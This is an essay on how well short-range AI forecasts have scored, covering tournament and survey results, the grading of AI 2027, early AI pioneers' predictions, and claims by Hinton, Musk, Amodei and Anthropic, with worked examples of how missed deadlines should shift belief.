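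Both are right, because the failure is evidence that the model was overconfident, and the direction of the failure is evidence about where its central estimate should move. Neither shows which way the next break will go. A forecaster who has just seen an event the model gave a 4% chance should also widen the range of possible dates. The February 2027 date deserves particular caution, because it comes from only the small share of the model's simulated futures that match the surprise, and the authors are still trying to work out why the model was wrong.

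A forecast of five to ten years is much less sensitive to such breaks than a forecast of 2027. If a superhuman AI researcher is one year away at the present pace, progress could slow to a fifth of that pace and the milestone would still arrive by the end of 2031. A larger risk to the five-year forecast is that much more work remains than estimated, which a better measure of the current pace wouldn't reveal.

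### What could slow progress down?

Computing power is one possible limit. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but researchers need chips to run experiments, and automated researchers would too. Lifland and his colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. For example, if doubling either labour or computing power multiplied progress by √2, and computing power stayed fixed, employees would have to become about 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7 times.

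Some recent gains may also be impossible to repeat. Companies have shifted more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% increases it fiftyfold, but can't do so again. Further growth would have to come from more total computing power or better methods.

Human labour could also remain a limit. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if that analysis is sound, it covers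 only the first year of a five-year forecast.

Companies or governments could also decide to go slower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies set common limits using loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes his company's loss curve and discusses the drawbacks of using loss this way. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If it gets one, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher and its forecast would not have been wrong, because the forecast assumed no such slowdown.

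## How have recent AI forecasts of one to five years scored?

The most relevant evidence on how far to trust a forecast about AI in 2031 is how well people have forecast AI over the past few years. AI forecasts of one to five years match short timeline claims in both range and subject, while the futurists' record covers longer ranges and Tetlock's covers other subjects. Some of the same people made both the forecasts and the timeline claims. Most of the forecasts are about *indicators*, such as test scores and revenue, rather than the date when transformative AI will arrive.

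### Two forecasts from before ChatGPT

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), the story's technical forecasts held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they worked, and then to act as agents, alone or in organised groups. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He also expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to recoup the cost of training runs over $100 million.

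This forecast's success may seem surprising because it was a narrative with many steps. Nardo attributes it to forecasters like Kokotajlo taking steady exponential trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. If so, the technical half was largely trend extrapolation, and the political half failed because politics offered no comparable trend. But people remember this story partly because it turned out well, so a group recruited in advance is a fairer test.

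The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited such a group. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. Its participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers, according to Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

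| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the forecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes always happened together or not at all, the chance of all four could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

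The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. AI progress is neither, so the result only indirectly supports extending trends in AI.

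### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would stand a year later. They were mostly readers of a newsletter called the AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
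|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was somewhat too high and two were too low. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so respondents who answered later had a much smaller change to predict.

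The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of about 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three related questions can't show much about forecasting skill, but respondents forecast these less accurately than the benchmarks.

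The respondents' worst miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Applying the respondents' growth rate to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for less than half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, much faster than they expected.

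Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, made a similar mistake. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she forecast at $17 billion. She points out that the usual complaint is the opposite, that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

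Optimists did much worse in a third review of 2025, by Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata. Each year she collects notable public predictions about AI and grades them when they come due. Eight of the 11 she graded for 2025 had overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model scored 37.2%. The one clear underestimate was Taylor's own. She acknowledges a selection effect, since people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive.

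### AI 2027, graded by its authors

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they included dated figures to check later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each figure by its pace, meaning how fast reality moved compared with the scenario. The scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025. The valuation reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months rather than the scenario's two.

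In February 2026 the overall grade was about 65% of the predicted pace. The individual results varied a lot:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run.
- AI's contribution to the speed of software research was well behind, mainly because the authors had overestimated it at the start.
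- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace by one version of the prediction, and 0.66 times by another. The authors had originally published a graph with an error in it.

The grade also depends on how the authors combined these results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category.

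Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise with evidence up to July 2026 and put the pace at 70–90%, with about 75% as their working figure. The two grades cover different predictions, so the whole rise from 65% can't be read as an acceleration. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Removing the first group probably raised the grade, though removing the second may have lowered it.

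The scenario was least accurate about people and governments. It predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, which seems not to have happened. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how many Americans would name AI as a leading national problem. On technology, it estimated that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, close to the measured gap of about four months.

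Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrongly predicted in his widely read June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, that models anyone can download would fall further behind as American companies guarded their methods. Two years later, Chinese models of this type were still only months behind. Computing power had grown roughly as he forecast, and investment had grown faster. His best-known prediction, that models would be doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027, has not yet reached its date.

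### Forecasts for 2026

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a standing panel that regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Most of its superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% in a year of the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had joined the panel, used its forecasts to compare predictions by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, though by less, and only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic.

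| Indicator | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

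Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most of the panel's. He expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, so he was wrong by more than three years on a forecast that looked about five years ahead. His median forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was $225 billion by the end of this year, which may prove too optimistic.

The second row looks even worse for the experts, because their median forecast for the end of *2030* was also 33%. They described a five-year climb and it was over within weeks, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. A commenter there supplied a useful correction. The test had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant five correct answers. The leading models had each solved one, but not the same one, and between them they had solved three. The new model therefore added two problems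 to what AI could already do. (Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, for a benchmark whose problems change over time.)

For METR's time horizon, one can work out what kind of trend would produce the experts' answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says the figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. A little over eight months remained in the year:

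- doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours grows to about 3.4 hours
- doubling every four months, 1.5 hours grows to about 6.4 hours

The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours, and Todd's was six hours. The experts' forecast matches METR's trend since 2019, and Todd's nearly matches the faster recent trend, though they may not have reasoned from those trends. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model.

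The experts' longer-range answer is harder to reconcile with either trend. They gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the 80% level by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight is about one and a quarter doublings, so if it takes from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, each doubling takes more than three years. The two medians may not describe any one expert's view, but as a group the experts expected the trend to hold for eight months and then slow to less than a fifth of its long-run pace. The superforecasters, who had lagged behind the experts in 2022, put the same milestone at 2028.

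### Why did the reviews point in opposite directions?

Taylor found that most predictions about 2025 had expected too much of AI, while Todd found that almost everyone had expected too little over the 18 months to October 2026. The periods overlap, so the difference can't be explained simply by AI progress falling short of expectations first and exceeding them later.

Part of the answer is that they graded different things. Taylor's collection contains many claims that something dramatic would happen by a given date, and such a claim is false even if the event comes only a year late. One person in it gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2025. These are famous open problems in mathematics. Taylor correctly marked the claim false. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had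 given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, and the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected it around 2054. The optimist's date was nine months too early and the median researcher's was almost three decades too late, but a tally of hits and misses counts both as wrong.

This can't explain everything, because Cotra was forecasting numbers too, and she overestimated most of the benchmarks for 2025.

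Who made the forecasts mattered at least as much. FrontierMath allows a fairly direct comparison. Around the end of 2024, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, with about eight more months of evidence, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected less. The survey's median forecast was almost exactly right, while Todd and most of the panel were far too low. If Epoch AI had surveyed LEAP's panellists instead of AI Digest's readers, its review of 2025 would probably have found much larger underestimates.

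Epoch AI found that respondents in its sample who expected machines to outperform people at everything before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate overall. The group with later timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

A change of pace explains some of the rest. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Disappointment probably also encouraged caution among people who made forecasts for 2026 during 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recalls that people in the industry had hoped training models on problems with checkable answers would also make them better at messier work, but that those hopes faded as 2025 went on.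 The AI Futures Project pushed its own dates back that year, then brought them forward in 2026.

Still, people underestimated revenue in both periods, so an acceleration in 2026 can't be the only reason. Todd also says he extrapolated low benchmark scores by addition when they tend to grow by multiplication, a mistake that would have caused errors at any pace of progress. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same trend takes it to 8% and then 16%, but someone who adds two points each time will expect 6% and then 8%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected this and accepted the faster trend.

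### Right about the economy, wrong about the technology

Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Most of the LEAP panel slightly underestimated AI use at work, expecting people to use it for 4% of their work by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. The AI Digest's readers overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

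So the people who correctly expected little change in GDP were often the same people who expected AI capabilities to improve far more slowly than they did. Their GDP forecasts deserve some credit, especially compared with claims that AI would replace half of all office workers within months. But someone might expect little change in GDP either because they think AI is improving slowly, or because they think it is improving quickly but companies will take years to reorganise around it. The GDP figures in 2026 fit both beliefs, but only the second also fits the test scores.

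Revenue doesn't fully support either camp. If AI were getting better only at tests, customers would have little reason to increase their spending nearly fivefold in a year. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered wildly aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Yet $100 billion is still tiny beside the world economy, and what customers pay is an imperfect guide to how much more they produce. Fast revenue growth shows that companies find AI worth buying, but this is far from enough to show an industrial revolution.

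### From indicators to a date

The AI Futures Project uses its grades to adjust its dates. In *AI 2027*, AI advances rapidly from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start of this advance to around December 2027 and the end to mid-2029. The project then delayed the start by about six more months, to mid-2028, and the end by about another year, to mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

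The calculation is reasonable if the rest of the scenario is as sound as the part whose dates have passed, but that is a large assumption. The predictions for 2025 mostly extrapolated measured quantities, whereas those for 2027 depend on AI taking over AI research, which nobody had observed when the scenario was written.

Todd estimates that things company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months, which he calls only a little too optimistic. If the delay is a fixed number of months, AGI that a leader expects in three years would take three to four. If the delay grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, it could take up to nine. Fye and colleagues found that errors in older technology forecasts did grow roughly in proportion, but forecasts of only a few months can't show whether the same is true of company leaders' forecasts.

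Accuracy on indicators hasn't yet distinguished people who expect transformative AI soon from people who don't. Epoch AI's two groups scored alike. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. One reason may be that the disagreement is about what the indicators show. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Two people with such different views could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether those scores measure progress towards AGI.

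One question in the tournament bears directly on the date. It was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. The same superforecasters had a median date of 2060 for a less demanding kind of advanced AI. They underestimated progress up to 2025, which is a reason to raise the 1% but doesn't show by how much.

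## What happens when a short timeline claim comes due?

Forecasts of AI test scores and revenue can soon be checked. People who expect transformative AI within five to ten years often say the same of their own predictions, but the most important of these are about AI doing a whole job, or everything people can do. Researchers and executives have made such predictions since the 1950s, and the predicted dates for several have passed.

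### The pioneers' dates

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He published the prediction in 1958 with his colleague Allen Newell. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post, quotes that version, which made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. Because he had named an event and a date, it is clear that he was wrong.

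Other early predictions are harder to grade. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources and concluded that people often exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones. Several come from Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field.

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | False |
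| Minsky, 1961: machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | None stated; he died in 2016 | Too vague to grade |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Roughly the 1990s | False |
| Minsky, 1970, according to *Life* magazine: a machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | False, but he denied saying it |

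Only the chess prediction and the 1970 quotation had horizons of ten years or less. The rest belong with the forecasts made decades ahead, so they are weak evidence about short timeline claims.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon's 1960 forecast was about human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. But comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines can do all of it. That passage therefore qualifies Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one, which failed.

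The most famous short timeline claim of the period is a 1970 quotation attributed to Minsky. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported Minsky as giving a range of three to eight years, and added that many of his colleagues wanted to allow 15 years. Minsky denied the quotation at the time and later called it made up. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald", and one of the robot's developers complained that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. Minsky recalled thinking that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years, a range too wide for a missed deadline to embarrass him.

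### Radiologists, cars and code

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though "it might be 10 years". The ten-year deadline arrived this year.

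Hinton's claim failed badly as a forecast about jobs. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading the images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice depended on how radiologists spend their time, and diagnosis takes up only about a third of it.

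Assessments of Hinton's prediction differ. When Gans wrote in 2025, most of the AI models in use could look for only one condition in one kind of image. Knowable Magazine says AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, and credits Hinton with predicting this. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His sentence about deep learning can be read as being about image analysis alone. But he also compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down, which only makes sense as a remark about their careers.

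Elon Musk's forecasts of self-driving cars have been easier to judge wrong. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported that he thought Tesla was two years from a car that could drive itself on any road in any conditions. In April 2019 he was "very confident" of having robotaxis on the streets in 2020 (Dennin, *Tesla Autonomy Day*). In early 2025 he said that owners in many American cities might be able to sleep on the way to their destination by the end of that year. None of this happened on time. PCWPlus' *Musk önvezető álma még mindig nagyon messze van* reports that in April 2026 he moved unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the last quarter of the year at the earliest, and admitted that the hardware in about four million Teslas can't support it.

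Tesla has made progress on driverless cars. Its Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, began operating in Austin in September, though only inside mapped zones. Its rival Waymo runs driverless taxis commercially in eight states. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Musk told shareholders two days ago he was 99% confident that driverless Teslas would work "everywhere on Earth next year". If he is wrong, that forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible. Even this claim is ambiguous, because a car might be able to drive in a country whose regulators don't allow it to.

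Musk's claims have come due for years without settling the argument, because he replaces each missed date with a new one and many people still listen. A short-range claim can be tested early, but the test is useful only if someone records the result and takes it into account. Hudson Labs (2026) has kept such a record for 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. It lists whether each prediction came true by its deadline and, separately, when the event happened, if it did. Readers can use this to distinguish a forecaster whose dates are always two years too early from one who is simply wrong.

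The shortest of these forecasts came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, judged the 90% forecast false as of September 2025. Commenters disputed whether Amodei meant lines of code or economically useful code, and whether he was talking about the whole world or companies like his own.

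Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also thought the forecast had failed, though he found the situation somewhat complicated. He guessed that AI was already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the forecast was right about the direction of change. But "most" can be well below 90%, and the twelve-month forecast cannot fail because it says only what "may" happen. Greenblatt objected more to using the share of code written by AI as the measure. In 2025, when AI was already writing much of their code, some Anthropic employees estimated that it sped up their work by only 20–40%.

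### Do the dates stay the same distance away?

People have long joked that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single date. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date that far away makes a researcher's work sound relevant but can't be proved wrong during their current career.

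The researchers also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support the idea.

Their best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the spreadsheet column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which is different from whether an expert made it. Some people, including Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by profession:

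| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The cluster remains after the correction, but mainly among futurists and people working on AGI. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70% of its forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012.

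A larger sample from the early years, however, gave longer timelines. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) discusses a 1972 survey in which 63 computer scientists gave a median of 50 years until human-level AI. The 95 predictions include only 11 others from before 1980. So AI researchers as a group were not saying "20 years" in 1972. Their median date, 2022, passed without an AI that most people would call human-level, so even many of the cautious answers were too early.

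A forecaster can keep pushing back the predicted date of AGI in good faith. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of no AGI for *n* years is then 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 6.6 years. This person will therefore say "six or seven years" every year until AGI arrives, without ever changing the 10% estimate. They should eventually lower that estimate, though, because if it were right, there would be only a 12% chance of going twenty years without AGI.

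The mathematician I. J. Good predicted a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1962. In 1962 he guessed that a machine would set off an explosion in science by 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 24 years, around 1994, give or take ten years.

Most prominent AI forecasts have lately become shorter. Hassabis, for example, has gone from three to five years to two to three, so he no longer has the protection of a date beyond the end of his career. Musk's record on self-driving cars is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, since he has been saying for 11 years that full autonomy is one or two years away.

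### Why a passed deadline may settle little

Forecasters use the word AGI for different things. In jessicata's collection of forecasts, the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, by which he meant an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. David Patterson saw "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026, and meant AI capable of doing all jobs. Taelin's company missed its deadline, but AI has since solved mathematical problems far beyond most programmers, so AGI in his sense probably exists. Patterson's deadline is less than four weeks away, and his forecast is about to fail because AI still can't do jobs such as plumbing.

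Even a perfectly clear claim may not settle much if the forecaster gave it a probability. Suppose that Ann gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, Bob gives it 10%, and you start out trusting them equally. The odds between them shift by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

- If AGI arrives, Ann gave this 60% and Bob gave it 10%. The odds become 6 to 1 for Ann.
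- If it doesn't arrive, Ann gave this 40% and Bob gave it 90%. The odds become 9 to 4 for Bob.

In the second case, you would still have a 31% chance of being right to prefer Ann's view, so reaching the end of 2030 will not refute people like Ann.

Checking every year doesn't help if the only thing to check is whether AGI has arrived. Suppose Ann and Bob each spread their probability of AGI evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, so Ann gives each year 15% and Bob gives each year 2.5%.

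| No AGI by the end of | Ann had given this | Bob had given this | Odds for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% | 97.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 2028 | 70% | 95% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2029 | 55% | 92.5% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 2030 | 40% | 90% | 2.25 to 1 |

The four checks together give the same 9 to 4 as a single check at the end. You can learn more only if Ann and Bob also disagree about other things. If Ann gave 60% and Bob gave 10% to each of three unrelated events, and none of them happened, the odds for Bob would be (9/4)³, or about 11 to 1. In practice, milestones on the way to AGI are related, so you would learn less from three of them.

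Confident claims are much easier to refute. If Ann had said 95%, a miss would make the odds 18 to 1 in Bob's favor, and Musk's 99% would make them 90 to 1. People who give moderate probabilities for short timelines are more careful than Musk, but an uneventful 2030 will be weaker evidence against them.

A condition can also make a claim hard to test. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The condition is reasonable, because someone forecasting technical progress needn't also forecast politics. But some slowdown is quite possible, and people will disagree about whether it was substantial. For example, a three-month delay for licensing would hardly excuse a forecast that was wrong by three years.

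Forecasters can mostly fix this by saying in advance what would count as a slowdown and how likely they think one is. If someone puts the chance of AGI at 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 30%, their overall chance of AGI is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, which can be tested whatever governments do.

### Making Anthropic's prediction checkable

Greenblatt tried to deal with these problems in autumn 2025 for one of the boldest short timeline claims. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic had written that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

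Anthropic's original wording was less firm than it looks. Greenblatt noticed that Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post about the recommendations, but the document it submitted said that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Amodei wrote in his essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt decided to treat the prediction as a probability of about 50%, compared with his own estimate of 6%.

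He then turned Amodei's description into three abilities:

1. AI can carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would.
2. AI can do virtually all the research that people could do remotely at any given company, in most scientific fields.
3. AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He read "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year. If AI obviously lacks these abilities at the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. He thought the first ability would be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. Outsiders may have to wait if a company doesn't release its best system.

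Anthropic's prediction can be read in other ways. A commenter on Taylor's collection thought the company was only predicting AI that could do what a Nobel laureate does in hours, days or perhaps weeks, a much lower bar than a discovery that takes years. Amodei's description includes proving unsolved theorems, and AI has done that. But Greenblatt published his criteria well before the deadline and invited Anthropic to correct him, so the company would have a weak case for objecting to them next July.

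Since July 2027 was a long time to wait, he also worked backwards from the prediction to set milestones for 2026. He compressed the scenario in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027, and took the milestones from the compressed timeline.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day of an engineer's work |
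| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. He wrote that if progress by June matched the table, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the table, he would shorten his timelines, and he thought Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

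That last case seems to have happened. He had calculated that METR's trend would reach three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and METR measured slightly more than that in May. He expected annualised revenue at AI companies to be around $100 billion in May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that in July 2026, so he was too cautious on both. But METR found this autumn that AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the core of Anthropic's model training, which is hard to reconcile with AI doing virtually all research engineering by now.

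The speed-up of engineers was supposed to be the central milestone, but it has been the hardest to judge. The Anthropic employees' estimate of about 4 would exceed the June figure, while METR's measurement of at most 1.2 would fall short of even the March one. Greenblatt had warned that the speed-up might be tricky to judge.

If powerful AI has not arrived by next July, the odds will move from even to about 1.9 to 1 in Greenblatt's favour. If it has, they will be more than 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Greenblatt recognised this asymmetry and wrote that nobody should change their mind too much over one failed 50% forecast, but he wanted the people who made it to admit that it had failed.

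### Honest revision and moving the date

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, but it is hard to distinguish this from moving a date because the forecast is about to fail.

One sign is whether forecasters give reasons that somebody could have checked beforehand. Greenblatt's are unusually good because he wrote down in advance what would change his mind. Hinton admitted an error, and his explanation is plausible, but he narrowed the meaning of his claim nine years after making it. Nearly anyone can also use the defence "wrong on the timing but not the direction", which would work equally well for Simon's prediction about chess.

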